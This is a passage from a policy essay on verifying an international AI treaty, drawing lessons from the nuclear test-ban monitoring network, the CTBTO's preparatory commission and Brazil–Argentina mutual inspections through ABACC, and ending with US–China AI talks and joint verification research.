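The diplomats negotiated the treaty while the third test was running, and they based its plan for seismic stations partly on the Group's network. By August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature, 32 of the treaty's 50 planned primary stations and 38 of its 120 planned auxiliary stations were already taking part in the test, about 41% of the total. The Group removed stations that the treaty would not use and encouraged countries with planned stations to join.

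The Arlington centre operated until early 2000. By then it had received data from more than 200 facilities of several kinds, and its reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, according to Console, who was a member of the Group. Its software went to the new International Data Centre in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the Group's members also moved to Vienna, as staff or delegates.

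The International Monitoring System now covers explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere. Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues (2002), in *Cheaters beware*, give its planned size as 321 stations, which use four methods:

| Method | What the stations detect | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 |
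| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 |

Radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismic station cannot do alone. Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, called the seismic method the most developed of the four monitoring methods and gave the Group much of the credit.

National institutes still operate many of the stations. NORSAR, for example, runs all six in Norway (NORSAR, 2025). A state could therefore try to falsify the data from its own territory. To prevent this, the Group recommended that stations digitally sign their data, and a field trial showed that the method easily revealed attempts to alter the data or gain access to the equipment. National AI testers could sign their logs in the same way. This would show whether anyone had changed a signed result, but not whether the institute had run a good test.

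The treaty has still not entered into force, and a preparatory commission in Vienna is responsible for having the system ready when it does (CTBTO Youth Group, 2026).

### Shared data, national judgements

The International Data Centre locates events, calculates their characteristics and can use standard criteria to screen out those that look natural. It does not accuse anyone of testing a bomb. The treaty's protocol leaves states to make the final judgement about what an event was.

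Each state can have a national data centre, which receives the recordings and bulletins from Vienna even if the country has no station of its own. The centre's experts can combine this material with other information and advise their government. The Group wanted the international centre to document its methods well enough for national centres to reproduce its results.

The Group avoided judging compliance. Its full name included the words "detect and identify seismic events", but in 1991, after 15 years, it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of an event. It told the Conference on Disarmament that identification was crucial for states "in their national monitoring of compliance".

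This division of labour probably made a single data centre in the United States easier to accept. About 50 people worked at the centre in Arlington in 1996, and only eight to ten of them were visiting specialists from other countries. But a Russian seismologist who distrusted the centre's bulletin could ask for the recordings and redo the analysis.

Leaving the judgement to states keeps the scientists out of disputes but does not resolve them. A government without good seismologists has to rely on somebody else's interpretation, and rivals may interpret the same recording differently. The treaty lets a state ask another to explain a suspicious event. If that fails, it can request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) warns that formal requests for clarification make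 a dispute very public, and that states have not settled how the council and the technical staff should act in that situation.

An AI treaty could divide the work in a similar way. An international laboratory might report that a model had completed a specified simulated attack in seven of ten attempts and leave states to decide whether the developer's government had broken its promise.

However, such a laboratory could not share its evidence as freely. A seismic recording is fairly safe to send to every government, but a record of a successful cyberattack may show readers how to carry one out. States would also need access to the model to repeat the test. If the laboratory had to withhold the record or the model, governments would have to take its word, as they took the OPCW's word about the control sample in the Salisbury case.

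### The conditions for success, applied to the Network

Both sides of the Cold War took part in the Group, though Console's list shows that the Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania missed the opening session in August 1976. They joined within a year, and by 1984 Moscow was running a data centre. Chinese experts were attending by 1986. The Network has met for two years without China, and the United States has taken part in only one of its three joint exercises. The Group's history suggests that countries can join late, but the Soviet Union joined before the Group had finished its first design and so had a say in it. China would have less reason to accept methods that American allies had already settled.

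The Group was also easier to join, because it was open to every member of the disarmament conference and other countries could take part by invitation. Dahlman thinks this official setting mattered because it encouraged governments to pay for stations and tests as well as send experts. The Network has no comparable parent body. The UN or the G20 could set up a group of government-appointed AI experts that included both institute staff and Chinese specialists, without the Network having to decide whether to admit China. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group within the UN for verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

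Seismic waves cross borders, so the seismologists could record them without any government's permission. In southern Norway, NORSAR ran a large array of seismometers that the United States had paid for. After the Cold War, researchers checked its recordings against American and Soviet test records and found that it had registered every test, according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Earthquakes also gave the Group constant practice. In 1984 the centres found nearly 19 events a day without needing any government to admit to a test.

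The institutes can similarly practise on models with downloadable weights. But a secret training run produces no signal detectable from a distance, apart from the heat and power use of a very large site. Inspectors would depend on access that the suspected state could refuse, and better cooperation among testers would not change that.

Seismologists also agreed on what they were measuring. The centres might dispute whether an event had happened, but seismologists in Moscow and Washington meant the same thing by its time, place and magnitude, and a mine's records could sometimes show who was right. When the institutes in the Network's pilot got different reading scores, they had no outside record to show which was closest to the model's true ability.

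Training compute is AI's closest equivalent to seismic magnitude. The members could hold an exercise in which several institutes estimate the compute used in the same training run from its hardware records and the model's design. The developer would then reveal the true figure so that the institutes could measure their errors, which they cannot do by comparing test scores with one another.

The Group's narrow task also helped. For political reasons it worked only on seismic monitoring, and it always knew that its work was for a ban on nuclear tests. The Network's mission is much broader, and no government has asked it to design a system for checking a particular rule. A request to specify how inspectors could verify a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would give it a comparable task without committing anyone to the limit.

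The Group also had stable leadership. It had two chairmen in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman, and Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary from the first meeting. Dahlman went on to head the treaty commission's working group on verification until 2006 (CTBTO's *New book on CTBT*), and Ringdal was one of the working group's task leaders until 2016 (NORSAR). The AI institutes could hardly promise to keep people that long, because companies pay more.

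Their methods would not last as long either. The Group's 1978 design is still the basis of the monitoring system, because earthquakes and bombs produce the same kinds of waves as they did then. The Network started testing much sooner, holding three exercises by July 2025, while the Group took eight years to hold its first large one. But a test that suits today's models may be too easy in a year. The procedures for sharing data, signing logs and tracing disagreements are the most likely to last.

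### Whether the experts or the end of the Cold War produced the treaty

A sceptic could argue that none of these conditions produced the treaty. The Group had its basic design in 1978, and Soviet and American centres were processing the same data in 1984, yet UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* dates the full negotiations to 1994–1996. Between 1984 and 1994, the Cold War ended, and Moscow and Washington each stopped testing. On this view, governments used the seismologists' system because they had decided, for other reasons, to stop testing.

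The treaty's other monitoring methods give some support to this view. The Group had not spent twenty years on infrasound or radioactive gases, and by Dahlman's own account both technologies were in their infancy during the negotiations, but governments still included them in the treaty. Governments evidently did not need long preparation to agree to use a method. In the 1990s, government experts studied how to verify the ban on biological weapons, but their work did not lead to an inspectorate.

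Still, the Group's work helped governments once they wanted a treaty. They could point to a working network when opponents said that nobody could verify a ban, and they had a data centre running before they signed. Dahlman has an obvious interest in emphasising this, but the 70 stations already in operation support his account. It is harder to establish how much the Group did to create the political will for a treaty, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without it.

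This gives the Network a reason to begin technical work before the United States and China agree on anything, because it may have little time afterwards. Negotiators completed the test-ban treaty in less than three years. If governments negotiated an AI treaty as quickly, institutes that started from nothing could perhaps run a test like the Group's first, with its lost messages and conflicting lists, but not one like its third.

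## Preparatory commissions and work before a treaty enters into force

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but a staff of 325 in Vienna supports its monitoring network. They work for a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds a treaty organisation before the treaty becomes binding. Governments could set up a commission for an AI treaty as soon as they had signed it. The commission could develop methods, train inspectors and hold trial inspections, but it could not make a state open its data centres.

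### From signature to entry into force

States usually join a treaty in two steps. A government signs the treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. The state then ratifies it, formally consenting to its obligations, and in many countries the government needs parliament's approval first. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text, usually ratification by a certain number of states or by specific listed states. From then on it binds the states that have ratified it.

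A signature still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that had signed an AI treaty could hardly begin a forbidden training run in good faith, but it would not have to let anyone check whether it had begun one.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, the convention was due to take effect for it a month later. Syria announced that it would apply the convention provisionally in the meantime, and international inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October.

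Provisional application binds a state until it ends. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. But a state can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join, and Iran simply stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021. An AI treaty could use Article 25 to start inspections early in willing states, as long as their own laws let inspectors into private data centres.

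The test-ban treaty has no clause on provisional application. Its signatories run the monitoring system provisionally through a separate organisation, but the treaty's rules on inspections do not apply until the treaty enters into force.

### How the signatories created a commission

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. Eight weeks later the signatories adopted the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The resolution needed no ratification. It gave the commission "standing as an international organization" and the authority to make agreements, and it set these rules:

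- Every signatory is a member and pays a share of the costs based on the United Nations scale. A state more than a year behind with its payments normally loses its vote.
- Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance.
- The commission appoints an executive secretary and a provisional technical secretariat, whose staff must be nationals of signatory states.
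- The commission builds and provisionally operates the monitoring system, drafts the manuals, buys inspection equipment and prepares a training programme for inspectors.
- After entry into force, it transfers its assets and duties to the permanent organisation and ceases to exist.

The CTBTO's secretariat began work in March 1997. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 218 of its 325 staff worked on verification at the end of 2025. Its budget that year was about $139 million, counting one euro as one dollar. The commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations.

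Much of this still depends on states' goodwill. Of the 89 countries that host monitoring facilities, only 42 have an agreement in force with the commission on matters such as customs exemptions. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, compared with about 95% of the dollar portion a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications* (2026) describes the EU's concern about unpaid contributions and a frozen budget.

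A host can also withhold data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. An AI commission that collected power readings or chip logs before its treaty entered into force would have the same weakness, and hosts would be most likely to stop sending data when other states most wanted it.

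### Detecting North Korea's tests

North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of its declared nuclear tests. According to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, about 60% of the planned network was operating at the time of the first test, on 9 October 2006. Twenty-two stations recorded that explosion. Two weeks later a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 km away, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear.

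Sixty-one stations recorded North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, and 96 recorded the third, in February 2013. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* attributes the increase partly to new stations and partly to the larger explosion in 2013. No station found radioactive traces of the 2009 test, and the network detected xenon from the 2013 test about 55 days after the explosion. The network also detected two tests in 2016 and a much larger one on 3 September 2017. Thirty-six seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection of the 2017 test, and analysts later raised its estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 (CTBTO, *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2017).

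The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests, so a provisional body's data can be useful to an organ that already has binding powers. But these cases were politically easy because North Korea announced the tests, and the CTBTO commission did not have to persuade anyone that they had taken place.

### What the commission cannot settle

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China denies testing. The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events in the area, 12 seconds apart. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). That is about 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd said the two events were far below that level. The data were not enough to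 determine their cause with confidence.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to address such disputes, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force, so for now the commission can only practise. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), it brought about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia for a trial inspection scheduled from 10 October to 20 November 2026. People nominated by the signatories played the inspectors. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported that they searched about 900 km² for sites the organisers had planted. The commission had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It had to move and postpone the Namibian exercise after Sri Lanka withdrew as host.

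Governments are therefore looking for ways around the delay in the CTBT's entry into force. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls for voluntary measures at the test sites to show that no small explosions are taking place. Arms control groups proposed this as early as 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature. In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Two governments can agree on such visits quickly, but either can call them off.

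### The 44 states that must ratify

The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states on a list in its second annex have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine ratifications are missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
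| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew the ratification | Russia |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia remains a signatory. Indonesia was the last state on the list to ratify, in February 2012. Since Russia revoked its ratification, only states outside the list have signed or ratified. Papua New Guinea ratified in March 2024, and Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 188 (Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*).

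The political climate for the test ban has also worsened. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing.

The negotiators could have foreseen the deadlock, because India objected to the list during the negotiations and said it would not sign. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it with the list intact. The rule ensures that no nuclear-armed state has to accept inspections while a rival stays free to test, but it also allows North Korea alone to prevent inspections in every other country.

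### The commissions that finished their work

Other agreements with inspectorates set conditions that were easier to meet.

| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Time from opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18 states, including three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the UK and the US | 9 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The Soviet Union, the UK, the US and 40 others | 20 months |
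| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 51 months |
| Test-ban treaty | All 44 listed states | Not in force after 30 years |

The IAEA's preparatory commission, which had 18 member states, started in October 1956, when the Statute opened for signature. Over about a year, it prepared the agency's first programme, its budget and the first General Conference, which met in October 1957.

The OPCW's preparatory commission first met in February 1993, a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. It recruited and trained inspectors before the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, so the permanent organisation could begin inspections that June. The organisation also inherited technical disputes that the commission had failed to resolve and that still required political decisions.

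When Hungary supplied the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1996, setting the treaty to enter into force 180 days later, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. A state that missed that deadline would have had no seat on the first Executive Council and no nationals among the inspectors, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The United States and China ratified four days before the deadline, and Russia ratified in November 1997.

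The test-ban treaty's signatories face no such pressure, because they can vote in the commission, receive its data and send their nationals to work there without ratifying. A commission that works well can therefore make it more comfortable to stay outside the treaty. This is a reason not to give signatories of an AI treaty every benefit of membership. For instance, they could join training and exercises but receive the confidential register of chips only after ratifying.

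A lower threshold would not have solved the dispute over Lop Nur, because even if 65 ratifications had brought the test-ban treaty into force, inspectors could not have entered China until China ratified it.

### What an AI commission could do early

The division between voluntary and compulsory work would be similar for AI:

| Task | Possible now | Possible after signature | Needs entry into force or provisional application |
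|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Joint model tests and estimates of training compute | Draft manuals for inspectors | Manuals that bind the parties |
| Inspectors | Courses at national institutes | A common training programme and list of candidates | A legal right to enter a party's data centres |
| Trial inspections | Exercises between friendly states | Large exercises with volunteer hosts | Inspections that a party may not refuse |
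| Declarations | Voluntary lists of chips | A common format and a confidential register | A duty to declare everything, with checks |
| Findings | Published measurements | Technical reports to all signatories | Findings of a breach, with consequences |

A trial inspection could follow the Namibian example. A volunteer state might offer 20 data centres, and the organisers would hide 500 undeclared chips in one and a falsified training record in another. The stand-in inspectors would have two weeks to find both. The organisers should also count false accusations, because an inspectorate that often accused honest operators would soon lose access. To test the confidentiality rules at the same time, they could place a dummy trade secret in one building and check afterwards whether the inspectors had learned it.

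Rivals have exchanged declarations before a treaty existed. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Wyoming to share data on their chemical weapons and to visit each other's sites, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. An early exchange of chip inventories between the United States and China could work the same way. Each side could leave out whatever it wanted to hide, but the written figures would give later inspectors something to compare with factory and customs records.

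An AI commission could also help with domestic law. The CTBTO commission publishes model legislation and advises governments that are preparing to ratify. An AI commission could similarly draft a model statute that lets inspectors into private data centres and protects what they learn there. Countries could pass it before the treaty entered into force, so that inspectors would not have to wait for further legislation.

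A preparatory commission for AI would need to work faster than the one for the test-ban treaty, whose monitoring network was only about 60% operational ten years after the treaty opened for signature. If an AI commission took as long, it would probably finish its instruments after the chips they were designed for had gone out of use.

### Whether the Network could supply the staff

The Network is a forum without legal personality or staff, so it could not become a commission's technical secretariat. The signatories would first have to adopt a resolution like the one that created the CTBTO's preparatory commission in 1996, setting up a commission with legal standing, a budget and a small secretariat under an executive secretary. The commission could then contract individual institutes to develop tests and run exercises, and borrow some of their experts. The CTBTO commission already receives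 experts whose governments pay for them. Each institute might also need a new mandate from its own government, because its current one may not cover work for an international body.

Under the 1996 resolution, the commission was to take over the technical tests that the Group of Scientific Experts had begun and arrange an uninterrupted transition to the new monitoring system. A resolution on AI could follow this model by transferring the Network's joint exercises to its own preparatory commission.

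The commission should offer its contracts to qualified testers from any signatory state, as the OPCW does with its laboratories, rather than name the Network itself as the technical staff. The Network's membership would not match the list of signatories. If the United States did not sign, the Network would bring in American testers whose government had accepted no obligations. If China did sign, its testers would have no place because they are outside the Network. With China a signatory and the United States not, the rule in the 1996 resolution would allow the secretariat to hire Chinese nationals but not Americans.

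All three earlier commissions prepared for treaties whose text governments had already agreed on. Without a text, an AI commission would not know whether to train people to count chips, test models or both. Until governments agree on one, an expert group like the seismologists' or a coalition of willing states would be more suitable.

### Which states an AI treaty should name

Requiring the United States and China to ratify the treaty before it enters into force would ensure that it covered the leading developers, but would also give each country a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each leading AI state independently has a 70% chance of ratifying. A treaty that needs two named states then has a 49% chance of entering into force, and one that needs five has a 17% chance. If any three of the five are enough, the chance is 84%, but those three might include neither the United States nor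 China.

States watch one another's decisions on ratification. Russia used the American failure to ratify the test-ban treaty as a reason to withdraw its own ratification, so one refusal can lead to others. A ratification can also encourage a rival to follow, which is a reason for the two governments to arrange to ratify on the same day.

The treaty could instead enter into force once it is ratified by states that together host a certain share of the world's advanced AI chips. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a similar rule. It required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, stayed out. Russia had about 17%, so the others could not reach 55% without it, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005 after Russia ratified. With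 AI, a country that hosted 60% of the chips could block entry into force under any threshold above 40%. Governments would also need an agreed count of the chips, which does not yet exist.

Bringing the treaty into force in stages would avoid some of this difficulty. The duties to declare chips and admit inspectors could begin after 15 ratifications, while the limit on training compute would begin only when the United States and China had both ratified. The first members would get a working inspectorate without having to restrict their own developers before American and Chinese companies faced the same limit. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone had a comparable provision. Its conditions for entry into force were demanding, but a state could waive them and apply the treaty immediately with others that had done the same.

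With staging, the early inspections would cover few of the most advanced models, and developers might move large training runs to countries that had not joined. Still, a treaty in force among 15 states could give inspectors a legal right to enter their data centres, a right the CTBTO commission has not obtained at any test site in 30 years.

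## Brazil and Argentina inspecting each other through ABACC

Two countries can also set up inspections without waiting for a wider treaty. Brazil and Argentina did so in 1991, after each had secretly learned to enrich uranium and before either had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil. A similar exchange would let the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty needs most, inspect each other without first having to accept a new international agency.

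### From secret plants to a joint agency

Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In November 1983, weeks before it handed power to an elected president, Argentina's military government announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Brazil's navy was secretly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium as well. President José Sarney announced that the navy had succeeded in September 1987, two years after military rule ended in Brazil. Each government told the other before it told the public.

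The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both were under military rule. In November 1985 Sarney and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, declared that their nuclear work was peaceful and set up a joint working group. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988. The presidents could not measure uranium on these tours, so the visits verified very little. But they opened each country's most secret sites to the other, and specialists from the two programmes got to know one another.

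In November 1990 the next presidents of Brazil and Argentina, Fernando Collor de Mello and Carlos Menem, approved a common system to account for nuclear material. The two countries signed the treaty that created ABACC on 18 July 1991. It commits both to exclusively peaceful use and covers all their nuclear material, including naval material. Both congresses ratified it, and it entered into force on 12 December, less than five months after signature.

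That month the two countries and ABACC also signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, several years after they began inspecting each other.

### How the inspections work

ABACC is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission of four, with two members from each country, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between the two countries every year. Eleven other people do administrative and support work.

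The inspectors are not permanent staff. Each government nominates people who work in its nuclear industry, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions. At the end of 2024 it could choose from 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. That year's work was divided as follows:

| | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
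| Unannounced inspections, included above | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors called in | 27 Brazilians | 28 Argentines |

Argentina had twice as many facilities, but Brazil received about two and a half times as many inspector-days. One reason was that workers at the Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into storage from April to September, and ABACC had to watch almost continuously. The two countries have the same rights and duties, but the number of visits depends on what each is doing with its nuclear material.

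Between visits, ABACC uses the same accounting methods and equipment as the IAEA. In 2024 it processed 579 reports from the two countries, audited the books of nuclear facilities 95 times and applied 1,265 seals. It found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. It completed its 1,000th inspection in 2000, according to ABACC (2026), and has since passed 3,000. In 2025 it carried out 119 inspections with a pool of 98 inspectors.

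The inspectors ABACC sends to each country come from the other country's nuclear industry, so they are not neutral. But an Argentine engineer inspecting a Brazilian plant knows where someone might hide material and has good reason to look. Because Brazilians inspect the Argentine plants themselves, Brazil does not have to trust that Argentina's nuclear regulator is independent of the Argentine government.

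The arrangement is weakest after inspectors report a possible violation. The commission has two members from each country, so it could easily split evenly over an accusation. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. So far neither country has had to do this.

### Why the IAEA inspects as well

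Mutual inspection may satisfy Brazil and Argentina but leave other countries in doubt, because if both wanted a bomb, each could overlook the other's work on it. The four-party agreement guards against this by requiring the IAEA to reach its own conclusions about the nuclear material in both countries.

To avoid duplicating work, the two agencies inspect jointly, share measuring equipment and use common software to audit records. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Sharing saves money and reduces disruption at the plants, but a faulty or compromised camera could mislead both agencies. Each must therefore be able to check that the equipment is genuine and analyse the data for itself.

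Brazil has sometimes refused to show IAEA inspectors everything they wanted to see. In 2004, as it prepared to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, it put up panels that hid the centrifuges from them. Brazil said it was protecting its technology from industrial espionage. The inspectors needed to be sure that no one could secretly enrich uranium to higher levels or divert some of the product. Late that year the two sides agreed that the centrifuges could stay hidden while inspectors examined the pipes and connections around them.

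Brazil and Argentina have also resisted the Additional Protocol, which would widen the IAEA's access to undeclared activities, and neither had signed one by the end of 2024. Brazil argues that it has already accepted enough obligations, while the nuclear powers have not disarmed. ABACC has helped both countries resist pressure to sign. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made the Protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but agreed to accept a regional system like ABACC's in the meantime.

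A US–Chinese inspectorate could have the same effect. The two governments might be satisfied with each other's inspections and see no reason to accept stricter ones from anyone else.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Official contact between the United States and China on AI has grown quickly in 2026, from a low base. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI. The two governments instead began their talks with the dangers of advanced models in general. The Asia Society counts these talks among the most important results of Xi's summit with President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026.

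On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

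In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government to an "AI Dialogue". The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in words, but a treaty would have to define which systems it covered.

The American agenda for the dialogue includes testing advanced models before release, a subject the AI safety institutes know well. Bessent said in November that the two sides would exchange testing practices, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He did not commit to slowing development. China's public summary did not list testing, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. By 17 November, neither government had given a date for the exchange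 due that month, said who would staff the incident channel, or specified what would count as an incident.

Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An agreement between two countries would at least avoid the global regulation that Trump rejects, but it could not limit anything without restricting American companies.

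### China's testers

China's nearest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single government office, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association mainly represents China abroad. A foreign government looking for Chinese testers would therefore have to deal with the members themselves. The Shanghai laboratory, for instance, has published tests of leading models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

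The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, can require checks before AI services are released, a power the British and American institutes lack. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessments deal largely with forbidden content, including political content, and are not yet designed for the dangers an AI treaty would cover.

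Chinese regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, and *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, regards true independence as unrealistic. It suggests aiming for competence, transparency and oversight instead, and cites as a precedent China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese authorities that both belong to Party-led ministries. Mutual inspection would make the lack of independence less important, as it does in South America, because American inspectors would check the Chinese sites and the Chinese office would mostly inspect American ones.

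China is absent from the Network partly because it did not sign the Seoul Statement and because CnAISDA did not exist when the members first met in November 2024. Another likely cause is the reluctance that Adan and colleagues expected from the United States and its allies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

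China describes WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. When it proposed the organisation in 2025, it also spoke of helping developing countries benefit from AI and of coordinating rules and standards. These descriptions do not include testing models or checking whether a state keeps an agreement.

WAICO rests on an agreement between states, which the Network lacks, but the Network's members have experience of testing models together. If either became a treaty's inspectorate, one of the two leading AI powers would be asked to accept an organisation that its rival had helped to design without it. A bilateral agency would avoid the need to choose between them.

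### A joint paper on verification

Researchers from the two sides have begun to study how such an agency might verify claims. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The paper starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. "Models should be safe" is too vague to verify, but inspectors could try to confirm that a developer had run an agreed test on a particular model.

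Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people to examine a developer's work, proof-based verification uses cryptography to confirm a claim about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification uses instruments to monitor the chips and data centres. These approaches resemble the institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that the UN Scientific Advisory Board distinguished in 2025.

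ABACC combines human oversight with monitoring of the plants. It has no real equivalent of cryptographic proof, which might be the most useful addition for two countries that fear espionage. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with assurance that it used the right program and data, while keeping the data private. Dong, of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for tests that outsiders can repeat and records that reveal tampering. An American inspector could then confirm a Chinese test result without reading the model's weights. Inspectors would still need access to the buildings to look for undeclared work.

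The two countries would also have to trust the instruments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint work can leak sensitive information or let a partner do harm, for example through a hidden flaw in shared systems, but they consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Shih and colleagues look for ways to develop the methods so that both sides trust them, and acknowledge that some are much less mature than others.

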